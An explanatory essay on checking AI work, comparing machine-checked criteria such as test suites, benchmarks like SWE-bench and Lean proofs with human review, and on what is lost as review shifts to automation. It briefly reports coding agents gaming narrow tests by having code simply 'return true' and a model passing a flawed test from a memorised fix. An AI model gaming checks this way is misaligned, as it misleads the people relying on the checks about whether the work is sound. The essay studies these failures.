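# Judging AI Work by Formal Criteria or by Human Sense-Checking, and What Is Lost When Oversight Shifts

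## What are the two ways of checking AI work, and why is the balance between them moving?

AI systems now write software, prove theorems, summarise documents and answer customers' questions. There are two main ways to decide whether each piece of work is good enough to use. A *formal success criterion* is a condition, stated in advance, that a machine can check without judgement. For example, a program must pass its test suite, or a proof must pass a proof checker, which is a program that confirms each step of a proof written in a formal language. A *sense-check* is a person's judgement, after looking at the work itself, of whether it is right, reasonable and fit for its purpose. Software teams have used both for decades. A growing share of checking now relies on formal criteria, because AI systems produce more work than people can read.

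### One function, two checks

Suppose a company asks an AI for a function (a small self-contained piece of a program) that puts customer records in order of surname, so that the sales staff can look people up. The AI produces this:

```
def sort_customers(records):
    by_surname = {r["surname"]: r for r in records}
    return [by_surname[s] for s in sorted(by_surname)]
```

The company has three tests ready. The first gives the function four customers named Lopez, Adams, Chen and Baker and checks that it returns them in alphabetical order. The second checks that an empty list returns an empty list. The third checks that a list already in order comes back unchanged. The function passes all three, so by the formal criterion the job is done.

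Then a colleague reads the code and sees that its second line stores only one record per surname, so a second Smith overwrites the first. Sorting would leave only one of the company's forty Smiths. The colleague also knows that the programming language sorts capital letters before small ones, so a customer called "de Vries" would come after Zhang. The tests contain no repeated surnames and no surnames that start with a small letter, so they can't reveal either fault.

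The simplest formal criterion compares an output with a known answer. Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* gives the example of a function for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which must return 5 when given 15 and 20. Unit tests combine many such comparisons to check one small part of a program. HumanEval, an OpenAI benchmark of coding ability, uses unit tests. One of its problems asks for a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold, and seven test cases determine whether a model has solved it.

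A criterion can also be a measured quantity, such as running time or energy saved. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company gives each of its new Claude models. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to speed it up as much as it can, without causing it to fail any of the original tests of correctness. The speedup can be measured without anyone forming an opinion about the code. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged roughly 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

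A proof checker is the strictest kind of formal check. Tests try the sorting function on a handful of lists, whereas a formal proof can establish that for every possible list the output is in order and contains exactly the records that went in. The second condition is necessary because a function that always returns an empty list satisfies the first. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement correctly describes what the function should do.

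The colleague who spotted the missing Smiths used knowledge that appears nowhere in the tests. The list's purpose is to find people, so losing a record is much worse than sorting slowly. The colleague also knew from context that there were forty Smiths, and suspected from experience that code which files records under a name would mishandle duplicates. A reader also uses any explanation that comes with the work, such as comments in the code or the AI's own summary of what it did. Reviewers can lack any of these. In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, described in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), only 18% said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how far a change will affect the rest of the system.

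### How each check goes wrong

Any check on work has four possible outcomes: accepting good work, rejecting good work, accepting bad work, and rejecting bad work.

| Outcome | The check is the test suite | The check is a reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right pass (good work, accepted) | A correct function returns the expected lists | The reader follows the code and approves it |
| False pass (bad work, accepted) | The function above, which loses 39 Smiths | The reader skims, sees tidy code and approves it |
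| Right rejection (bad work, turned down) | A function that sorts from Z to A fails the test with four customers | The reader sees one Smith overwrite another |
| False rejection (good work, turned down) | A correct function files "de Vries" under D and fails a test whose expected list came from an older, cruder program | The reader distrusts a correct sorting method because it is unfamiliar |

How much a pass is worth depends on more than the check. Let *b* be the share of work that is bad, *f* the share of bad work that the check accepts, and *r* the share of good work that it turns down. Then the share of accepted work that is bad is

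*fb* / (*fb* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *b*)).

Suppose a test suite accepts 30% of bad functions and rejects 2% of good ones. If half of the functions are bad, about 23% of those it accepts will be bad. If only one in ten is bad, that share falls to about 3%. So a team can rely more on an unchanged test suite as its AI gets better at the job. But if the AI writes ten times as many functions and the rates stay the same, ten times as many bad ones will end up in the product, and the damage depends on that number.

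The two checks fail for different reasons. A well-built test suite gives the same verdict on the first function as on the ten-thousandth, but it cannot object to anything that its author did not foresee. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, observes that many tests cover what their author thought might go wrong, and that code can pass its unit tests and still break the feature it belongs to. (Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and edits code with little supervision.)

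Osmani describes several ways engineers can extend this limit. In a property test, an engineer writes down something that must always hold, and a program generates thousands of inputs to look for exceptions. The rule "as many records come out as went in" would expose the fault in the sorting function as soon as the program generated two customers with the same surname. A differential test runs an old system and its replacement on the same inputs and flags every difference, so a real customer list with two Smiths would also expose the fault. But the first test requires someone to think of counting the records, and the second requires a working older version. The older version can also be wrong about "de Vries", so Osmani recommends keeping a list of differences that the team has approved.

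A reader doesn't need such a list and can notice anything, including that the sales staff wanted the customers by region but asked for the wrong thing. But readers get tired. Two readers will disagree about the same code, and the same reader will judge it differently at different times. Unlike a test suite, readers can also be persuaded. If someone writes in a comment above the faulty line that it keeps every record, some readers will believe the comment.

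### Why less of the work gets a human reading

Code review, in which a colleague reads each proposed change before it joins the product, used to keep up because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Osmani (2026) calls this a happy accident in *Agentic Code Review*. An agent can now write a thousand lines in less time than a person takes to read a paragraph, while people read no faster than before. The essay *The Final Bottleneck* starts from the same reversal, and from the growing number of people who tell its author that they no longer know what is in their own code.

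By Anthropic's count, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, with Claude doing much of the writing and the engineer directing and reviewing. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality and that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but quantity is the relevant measure of the burden on the people who have to read the code.

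The growth has continued since. According to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), the number of changes landing each day in Anthropic's main shared repository rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. At five minutes a change, reading them all would take 26 people working full time at the May rate and more than 300 at the September rate.

Anthropic builds coding agents and uses them more heavily than most companies, but the trend is the same elsewhere. Nagappan (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, reports that the amount of code in each human-submitted change at Meta roughly doubled in a year, while the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Agents accounted for more than 80% of that growth, and the share of changes reviewed on time fell. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, reports that the median pull request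 (a code change proposed for review) grew by 64% across the companies whose data the analytics firm DX analysed. In the LeadDev survey, 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored that survey and has an interest in the result, but the figures from Meta and DX also suggest growing pressure on review.

One response would be to hire more readers, but cost is an obstacle. Huyen points out that people often turn to AI because human experts are too expensive, too slow or unavailable. A process that needs an expert to read every output loses most of that saving. Software teams face a similar limit. Osmani writes that without automatic checks, an engineer can run only one or two agents at a time, because everything they produce needs looking over. With such checks, the engineer can run dozens or hundreds.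 Engineers don't want the extra reading either. In research that Houck cites, developers said they would ideally spend about 7% of their time on review.

Some work is also beyond the reader's expertise, and then more time doesn't help. Huyen compares this to a student marking the teacher's solution. Most people can spot a mistake in a first-grader's arithmetic, but few can spot one in doctoral-level mathematics. The problem also arises in easier subjects. A gibberish summary of a book is easy to reject, but a person may need to read the book to judge a fluent one. A formal criterion, where one exists, avoids this problem. For example, a proof checker can confirm the steps of a proof that hardly anyone could follow.

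Developers of AI models have another reason to prefer automatic checks, because training requires so many of them. In reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores every attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose the reward for the sorting function is 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. If the model writes sixteen versions and four pass, the average reward is 0.25. A common form of the method weights each version by its reward minus the average. The four that passed get +0.75 and the twelve that failed get −0.25, so the model becomes more likely to write code like the versions that passed and less likely to write code like those that failed.

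That comes to 160,000 attempts across 10,000 tasks. A person who spent five minutes on each would need more than 13,000 hours, or six to seven working years, to check them all once. Developers can also train on human judgement by fitting a second model to people's ratings and using its predictions as the reward, but then the score comes from an imitation of the judge. A test suite is cheaper and gives a more definite result, but it would also give the full reward to the version that loses the Smiths.

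### Teams that no longer read the code

A few teams no longer have people read the code that AI writes. The most explicit is a group of three at StrongDM, a security software company, which began work in July 2025. Under the group's rules, described in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), people must neither write nor review the code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) places this approach at the top of Dan Shapiro's five-level scale of AI-assisted programming. That level is called the "dark factory", after plants that run with the lights off because robots do not need to see.

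*How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026), based on a visit to the team in October 2025, describes software that manages people's permissions across connected services. That is about the last thing one would expect anybody to build from code that nobody has read.

McCarthy recounts that the agents soon took shortcuts to pass ordinary tests, such as having the code `return true`, which satisfies a narrowly written test but does nothing useful. So the team moved to what it calls scenarios, end-to-end accounts of what a user is trying to do. These are often stored outside the codebase so that the agents writing the code do not see them. Simulated users run through the scenarios on agent-built working copies of Slack, Jira and other services. An AI model then estimates what fraction of the runs would satisfy the user.

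That last step fits neither definition. The AI model exercises judgement, so its estimate is not a formal criterion, and no person looks at the code, so it is not a sense-check. Much of what has replaced human reading in other companies is similarly mixed, combining automatic tests with an AI reviewer. McCarthy and Willison give no defect rates to show how well this works at StrongDM. McCarthy's benchmark is at least $1,000 of AI usage per engineer per day, which Willison calculates as $20,000 per engineer per month and finds hard to justify for most businesses.

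A team at OpenAI made it optional for people to read the code its agents wrote. In five months from late August 2025, the team, which grew from three engineers to seven, built an internal product of about a million lines, all written by the company's Codex agent. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) explains that people set priorities, turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria and validate the results, while agents review nearly all of one another's changes.

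The team kept exercising taste. At first its engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what Lopopolo calls "AI slop", because Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the code, good or bad. This did not scale, so they wrote their preferences down as mechanical rules, and background agents now scan the code for violations. A sense-check becomes a formal criterion when a person notices a fault once and a machine then checks every line for it. In the customer list example, the first reader to notice that a Smith was missing would write a test that counts the records. Somebody still has to notice the next kind of fault, and Lopopolo says the team does not know how well such a codebase will hold together over years.

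Anthropic's Claude Code team has partly replaced human review with AI review. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu said that a named owner still reads every change to the core of the product, while an AI reviewer increasingly does the whole review for the "outer layers". The shift took more than six months. People reviewed everything at first, and stopped reviewing particular files once the AI reviewer caught every problem they did. When a change causes an incident, the team adds it to the cases it uses to test the AI reviewer. Wang describes the resulting system, in which a program sorts changes by risk and requires zero, one or two human approvals. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that no one there keeps a complete picture of the code in mind.

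The results these companies publish look good but need careful interpretation. Between June and September 2026, merged changes to Claude Code more than doubled while the share the team had to undo fell by over 40%, according to Wang. But a team undoes only the mistakes it notices, and this team was changing its release process as well as its reviewing. At Meta, an automated system has approved and merged more than 331,000 changes. Nagappan reports that the changes it reviewed were undone at a third of the rate of others and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. However, the system selects low-risk changes, which should do better than the rest whoever reviews them. Neither comparison shows what would have happened if people had read the same changes.

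Human review may also have been less effective than it appeared. Before Anthropic introduced AI review, only 16% of its pull requests drew substantive comments from reviewers, and many were just skimmed, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. When the company later ran its AI reviewer over past changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs that engineers had let through and that later caused incidents on claude.ai. It would have missed the rest. Laycock (2026), in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, suggests that teams have been using code review to solve the wrong problems all along. If so, a new check should be compared with the hurried reading that changes used to get, which is much easier to improve on than a careful one.

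### Where people still do most of the checking

Checking works differently outside software. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed people who build AI agents and interviewed 20 teams for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026). The survey covered 86 systems in live or pilot use, in fields including finance, corporate services and healthcare. Asked how they evaluate their systems, 74% said that people check the outputs, 52% that they use an AI model as a judge, and 42% that they use rule-based checks, the closest of the three to a formal criterion.

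Those percentages are less certain than they look. Only 31 respondents answered the question, so 74% is 23 people, and even if they had been a random sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about 59% to 90%. Respondents could also choose more than one method, so their answers don't establish the paper's claim that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation". The fieldwork ended in November 2025, the same month that, by Willison's account, many developers saw coding agents become markedly more reliable.

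The pattern is easier to understand from the interviews than from the percentages. Coding agents were a rare case in which compilers and test suites gave a quick verdict, and most of the other teams had nothing comparable. When an agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval makes a mistake, the mistake comes to light when money is lost or a patient's approval is late, and no rule about the form of the output would have revealed it sooner. Pan and colleagues found the same difficulty in customer support, personnel work and compliance. All four reasons for the shift can apply in such fields, including the volume of output and the cost of experts, but a person still has to check the work because nobody has managed to write down in advance what a good answer is.

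Even in software, 82% of respondents to the LeadDev survey of November 2026 said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, while 58% said that they grasp the intent but not every detail. Kerner quotes the head of CodeRabbit, who explains that nobody can read all of the code line by line and do the rest of their job, "so people skim". A further 11% of respondents said that they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests, which means that a person still approves the change but does so relying on the formal criterion.

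## How can software pass its tests and still be rejected by the people who maintain it?

A reviewer who approves a change because it runs and passes its tests is relying on the tests to cover everything that matters. Researchers can study how often the tests do this in open-source projects by running a project's tests on an AI-written change and then showing the same change to a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the project.

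### What SWE-bench Verified measures

The three tests of the customer-sorting function were unit tests, which check only what a piece of code returns for inputs the test author chose, regardless of how the code produces the result.

SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies long used as a standard measure of coding ability, uses unit tests to grade repairs to real software. It contains 500 issues (reports of a bug or a missing feature) that developers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. An AI agent receives the text of an issue and the code from before the fix, then edits the code. Two sets of tests, which the agent does not see, are then run. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Tests in the second set pass on the old code and should still pass after the edit, so they can catch damage elsewhere in the project. The agent gets credit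 only if every test passes.

"Verified" means that people checked the tasks themselves. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers screened the problems for unclear descriptions and unsuitable tests, with three developers screening each problem. So people had already sense-checked this formal criterion.

### What maintainers thought of the passing changes

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study comparing these tests with maintainers' verdicts. It recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (which generates documentation) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 code changes written by five AI models, ranging in age from a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests.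 The maintainer either accepted each change or requested revisions and gave the main reason. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written a change, though its style may sometimes have revealed this.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, mixed in with the AI's work. They accepted only 68% of these, though the projects had merged all of them long before. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a change is bad. Most of the disagreement seems to have been about finishing touches, since the maintainers rated the human fixes, on average, 90% of the way to mergeable.

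METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 50%, because it does half as well as the human fixes did. The test scores need no adjustment, since every human fix passes the tests. Before the adjustment, the models scored on average 34.9 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests, and after it the gap was 24.2 points.

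The averages behind those gaps follow from a little algebra. Let *m* be the share of all attempts that the maintainers would merge, counting any attempt that failed the tests as a refusal. Dividing by 0.68 closed the gap by 10.7 points, so

*m*/0.68 − *m* = 10.7 points,

which makes *m* about 23%. The models therefore passed the tests on about 58% of issues and produced something the maintainers would merge on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Among changes that passed the tests, the maintainers turned down about six in ten, or about four in ten after the adjustment. METR describes the adjusted figure as "roughly half", which is slightly high.

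The baseline is the least certain part of this comparison, because it comes from only 47 human fixes and the study's error margins don't include its uncertainty. The true acceptance rate for human fixes could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. At 54% the gap would shrink to about 16 points, and at 80% it would grow to about 29. It would disappear only if maintainers accepted as few as 39% of the human fixes, so the gap is real for these models, but its size is uncertain. It also varied between projects, from 18 points at scikit-learn to 43 at pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its larger gap could reflect the project or the reviewer.

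Maintainers rejected changes for three main reasons. Some changes worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Some fixed the issue but broke other code. Others did not fix the issue, even though they passed the tests. Unit tests do not measure wordiness or adherence to conventions, but the two sets of tests are meant to catch the other two problems. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* (2026) quotes the study as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to such basic failures.

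The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes failed to fix the issue. Claude Opus 4 barely raised the acceptance rate, but on many issues where its predecessor had failed the tests, maintainers now complained only about quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Claude models.

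METR cautions that the agents might have satisfied the maintainers with better instructions or a second try. Each agent had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after the first review. The reviewing was also somewhat artificial, because the maintainers were looking at old versions of their projects without their usual automatic checks. They also had instructions to overlook missing tests, which made things easier for the AI.

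The study's other big limitation is its age, as it covers one old benchmark and no model later than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released in September 2025 and is well behind current models. The results can't be projected forward either. Scores from the maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but that difference largely disappears among models that were the best available at release. According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, one of the study's authors, expects such gaps to close quickly. He thinks AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold shortfall does not last long.

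### An earlier study with fewer tasks and more detail

In METR's *Research Update* (August 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and three from the Python testing tool hypothesis. The model passed the developers' tests in 38% of attempts. The researchers then read one attempt on each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to merge.

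The "none of 15" result is less damning than it sounds, because 11 of those attempts had failed the tests anyway. Only the other four can show whether people reject work that passes. If maintainers accepted 39% of passing changes, as they did in the later study before the adjustment, they would reject four in a row about one time in seven. The August reviewers also applied a stricter standard. All four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own, a fault the March maintainers were told to overlook. The August reviewers were METR researchers, and they had no human-written changes to review for comparison, which would have shown how harsh they were being.

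The smaller study shows what was wrong with the code. In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji, since many emoji consist of several characters. Its version passed all 26 test cases, including ones with emoji of a family of four and a waving hand. But stdlib already had a function for counting these multi-character units, and the agent had written its own code instead. It had also added redundant input checks, and its documentation, tests and formatting fell short of the project's standards. The researchers estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix these problems.

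For the four passing changes, the estimate averaged 26 minutes, while the tasks had taken the original developers an average of 1.3 hours. The estimates are rough guesses by people who had not written the code, but they suggest that a passing change could save a maintainer a lot of work even if it was not fit to merge. Passing the tests also indicated little about documentation and formatting, which were poor about as often in the changes that passed as in those that failed.

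### Correct changes that fail the tests

The tests also reject some correct code. OpenAI created the Verified version of the benchmark in 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular way of writing the code and so rejected other correct solutions. In 26, the tests checked for something that the problem description never mentioned. The remaining seven had various other flaws.

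METR's maintainers reviewed 31 changes, covering 27 issues, that had failed the benchmark's tests. They found that a valid change had failed on only one issue (3.7%).

Much of the difference comes from how each group picked its sample. OpenAI chose 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. If a problem's tests reject correct work, even a perfect programmer will usually fail it, so nearly all such problems should be in that group. o3 solved the other 362 problems reliably, which would have been unlikely if their tests were unreasonable. If none of those has a serious flaw, the 82 bad problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. METR did not select for difficulty this way, but its 31 changes came from a pilot and a later check, so they were not a random sample either. Even a random sample with one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

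The two percentages also measure different things. OpenAI counted problems whose tests could reject a correct solution, while METR counted issues whose tests had actually rejected one. An agent that gets the repair wrong will rightly fail, whether the tests are flawed or sound. The agents of 2024 and 2025 got many repairs wrong, so flawed tests had few correct solutions to reject. As models submit more correct repairs, flawed tests will cause a larger share of their remaining failures. A flawed test suite is therefore less useful for measuring a strong model than a weak one, which is why OpenAI looked for flaws when scores stalled around 80%.

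A model can also pass a flawed test by remembering the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require a setting named `edit_only` that the problem description does not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had introduced this setting around version 4.1. The fix was evidently in its training data, and a correct solution written without that knowledge would probably have failed the tests.

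OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. An automatic filter screened every task before people reviewed the suspicious ones, so the 30% applies to the whole benchmark, unlike the earlier 59.4%. The faults included tests that were too strict or too lax.

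### Omitted and wrongly stated criteria

A formal criterion can let bad work pass because it omits something the work needs, or make good work fail because it demands something unnecessary.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, describe an omission in the tests for another Django problem. The issue asked developers to change how Django hands over the password when it opens PostgreSQL's command-line program. The new method accepts only text, so the official fix converts the password to text first. The test tries only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 AI-written changes that left out the conversion passed, although they would fail for anyone whose settings stored the password as a number.

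The test has this gap because a developer wrote it to confirm one particular fix that already included the conversion, rather than to tell good solutions from bad ones in general. To see how common such gaps are, Yu and colleagues used AI models to write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 changes that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184, or about 20%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

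OpenAI gives an example of a wrongly stated criterion from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Users wanted its diagrams to show what type of data each part of a program expects. The developer who made the change happened to name a helper function `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name, but the issue never mentions it. If an agent produces correct diagrams but gives its helper a different name, the tests stop with an error before checking any of the diagrams.

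Adding tests can catch errors that earlier tests missed, but each new test can also misstate what the software should do. In *SWE-ABS*, an AI model rewrote tests that were too closely tied to the official fix so that they would accept other solutions, but some of the final tests were still too strict. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) reviewed 60 Django changes that the extra tests had rejected and 30 that they had accepted. Eight of the rejected changes were correct. Seven of these had failed because a test required an unstated detail, such as a helper's name or the wording of a message, and the eighth because the test itself was broken. Three of the accepted changes were wrong, each on an input that none of the tests tried. If eight in 60 of all the rejections in *SWE-ABS* were mistaken, the share of bad changes they reveal would drop from 20% to about 17%.

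Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) find the same trade-off in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, an audit of 33 studies and benchmarks that go back to repair programs predating today's AI models. Extra tests expose faults that earlier tests missed, but they also reject valid alternatives. The authors recommend that anyone who strengthens a test suite report both how many bad changes it catches and how many good ones it still accepts.

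Unit tests cannot detect some omissions. The emoji function returned the right text every time. The objection was that it duplicated code the library already had, which no test input would have revealed.

### Grading whether a maintainer would merge the change

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to turn more of a maintainer's objections into criteria a computer can apply. Its benchmark *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, grades whether a change is good enough to merge. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The grading method combines several kinds of check and comes largely from the first version, which Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe in detail in *Introducing FrontierCode*.

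| What the maintainer cares about | How FrontierCode checks it |
| --- | --- |
| The change does its job | Tests run on it, as in SWE-bench Verified |
| The project still builds and meets its style rules | The project's own build and style commands must finish without an error |
| The agent's own tests are worth having | They run on the old, unrepaired code, where they must fail |
| The change leaves unrelated code alone | Limits apply to the files and number of lines it alters, sometimes with an AI model's judgement of what kind of alteration it is |
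| A correct solution may use different names or wording | An AI model adjusts the tests to fit the solution, and then they run as usual |
| The code is readable and follows the project's habits | An AI model scores it against a written question |

Adjusting the tests directly addresses the `get_annotation` problem, since the tests could then load the helper under whatever name the agent had chosen. Two of the other checks depend on an AI model's opinion, so FrontierCode is only partly a formal criterion.

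The maintainer marks each item on the list as blocking or non-blocking. A change that fails any blocking item scores zero. Otherwise it earns a weighted share of the points for the items it gets right. One task, from a C++ project called jsonschema, asks for a new function, `LOG_WARNING`, to issue all the program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 kept sending the first line of a long warning through the new function and the remaining lines straight to the screen. Users would see no difference, but if somebody later changed `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line would go there. The maintainer had made this a blocking item, so the change scored zero.

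Each task's author looks for omissions by playing a lazy or dishonest programmer and trying to get a passing score with bad work. The author also looks for wrongly stated criteria by writing a valid solution quite different from the expected one and seeing whether it fails. Lu and colleagues report a false-pass rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, a figure that comes from Cognition's analysis of its own product.

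Version 2.0 has 43% more blocking items and puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, meaning unstated requirements that an agent should be able to work out. If the instructions report a bug in one place and neighbouring code has the same bug, the agent should fix both. This comes close to what OpenAI counted as a flaw in SWE-bench Verified. In one of OpenAI's examples, from the mathematics library SymPy, the description mentioned only one issue but the tests covered three separate ones, so agents that fixed only the one described failed. The difference is that a careful programmer can find the neighbouring bug by reading the code, but cannot guess that two other issues count. Many cases will be less clear, and a maintainer will have to decide what a competent contributor should have noticed.

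Writing the criteria also revealed faults in code that maintainers had already merged. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, partly because the audits found subtle errors in that change. In one case, an AI agent found a security hole in the accepted code, and Cognition reported it to the project.

When version 2.0 came out, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. On the previous version they had scored 54.6% and 53.3%. These scores are not merge rates. A change can clear every blocking item and still lose points for style, so by these criteria a maintainer would have accepted at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's attempts, and probably more. The scores also don't show whether the gap in METR's study has narrowed since 2025, because the tasks are harder and no maintainer reads the finished changes.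 The maintainers' judgement went into the criteria beforehand, so an agent loses no points for a fault that none of them foresaw.

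## What does a machine-checked proof leave for a person to check?

A machine-checked proof covers every case, unlike a test suite, but a person still has to check that the theorem is the one they wanted and that the proof checker works.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean, the most popular proof checker among mathematicians, is a programming language in which people can also write mathematics. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft. A theorem in Lean consists of a formal statement, which is often short, and a proof, which can be very long.

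In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) recalls that about a century ago the mathematician David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, "A" and "A implies B". Lean uses a different logical system, but every step still follows a fixed rule, so a machine can check it without understanding the subject.

People rarely write out every step of a proof. They give Lean commands called tactics, such as an instruction to simplify an equation, and each tactic is a program that tries to build the missing steps. A small program called the kernel then checks the finished proof. In an example from de Moura, someone tries to prove that 3 is odd, which means finding a whole number *k* with 3 = 2*k* + 1. Lean rejects the proof if they offer *k* = 2, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5, but would accept *k* = 1.

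Because the kernel checks the result, it doesn't matter how anyone found the proof. According to course notes from MIT, an AI system that searches for proofs can therefore be arbitrarily complicated and unreliable, as long as the kernel is sound.

Lean users share a library called Mathlib, which experts review. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that it contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Writing formal proofs used to be very slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and has roughly 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

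### Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explains what it takes to trust such a proof in a post on the Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). There are four questions to ask:

1. Does the formal statement say what the mathematician means?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

Buzzard illustrates the first question with Fermat's Last Theorem. It says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. A careless translation into Lean looks like this:

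```
∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

In words, for all natural numbers *x*, *y*, *z* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* does not equal *zⁿ*. But Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it because it is well formed. Requiring *x*, *y* and *z* to be greater than 0 corrects the statement.

Anyone who tried to prove the theorem would discover this mistake, because a sound kernel accepts no proof of a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. If the translator had excluded zero but written *n* = 3 instead of *n* ≥ 3, Lean would accept a proof of just that one case, which Leonhard Euler tackled in the eighteenth century.

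*zero-trust AI benchmark* (Hatfield, 2026) describes a February 2026 test of Gemini 3 Flash on 297 formal statements of unsolved problems. The test rejected any proof that drew a compiler warning or contained one of 19 banned words. One proof, which the model produced in 178 seconds, passed and appeared to solve number 24 on a list of open problems by the mathematician Ben Green. Another Lean user then pointed out that the formal statement was a trivial bound already in the literature, which someone had mistakenly labelled as open, and Hatfield withdrew the claim.

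Definitions can also hide an error. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) construct an example in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. Let *n* be the smallest natural number for which *x* + *y* = *n* has no solution in natural numbers. No such *n* exists, because *x* = *n* and *y* = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translator can therefore define *n* with that function, set *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and prove that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. This *r* equals 1 in Lean but is undefined in the English text.

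The second question can be hard to answer because compiling a large proof takes powerful hardware. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete files. The computer soon ran out of memory. Buzzard declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the proof compiled.

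The third question arises because the line a person reads may not be the theorem the kernel checked. Lean code can give familiar names and symbols new meanings. The file containing the main theorem may not even have been compiled, which is why the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* checklist includes checking that it was. A program called comparator deals with both problems. Somebody writes a short file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorem, with the placeholder `sorry` where the proof would go. Comparator then checks that the submitted code proves exactly that statement.

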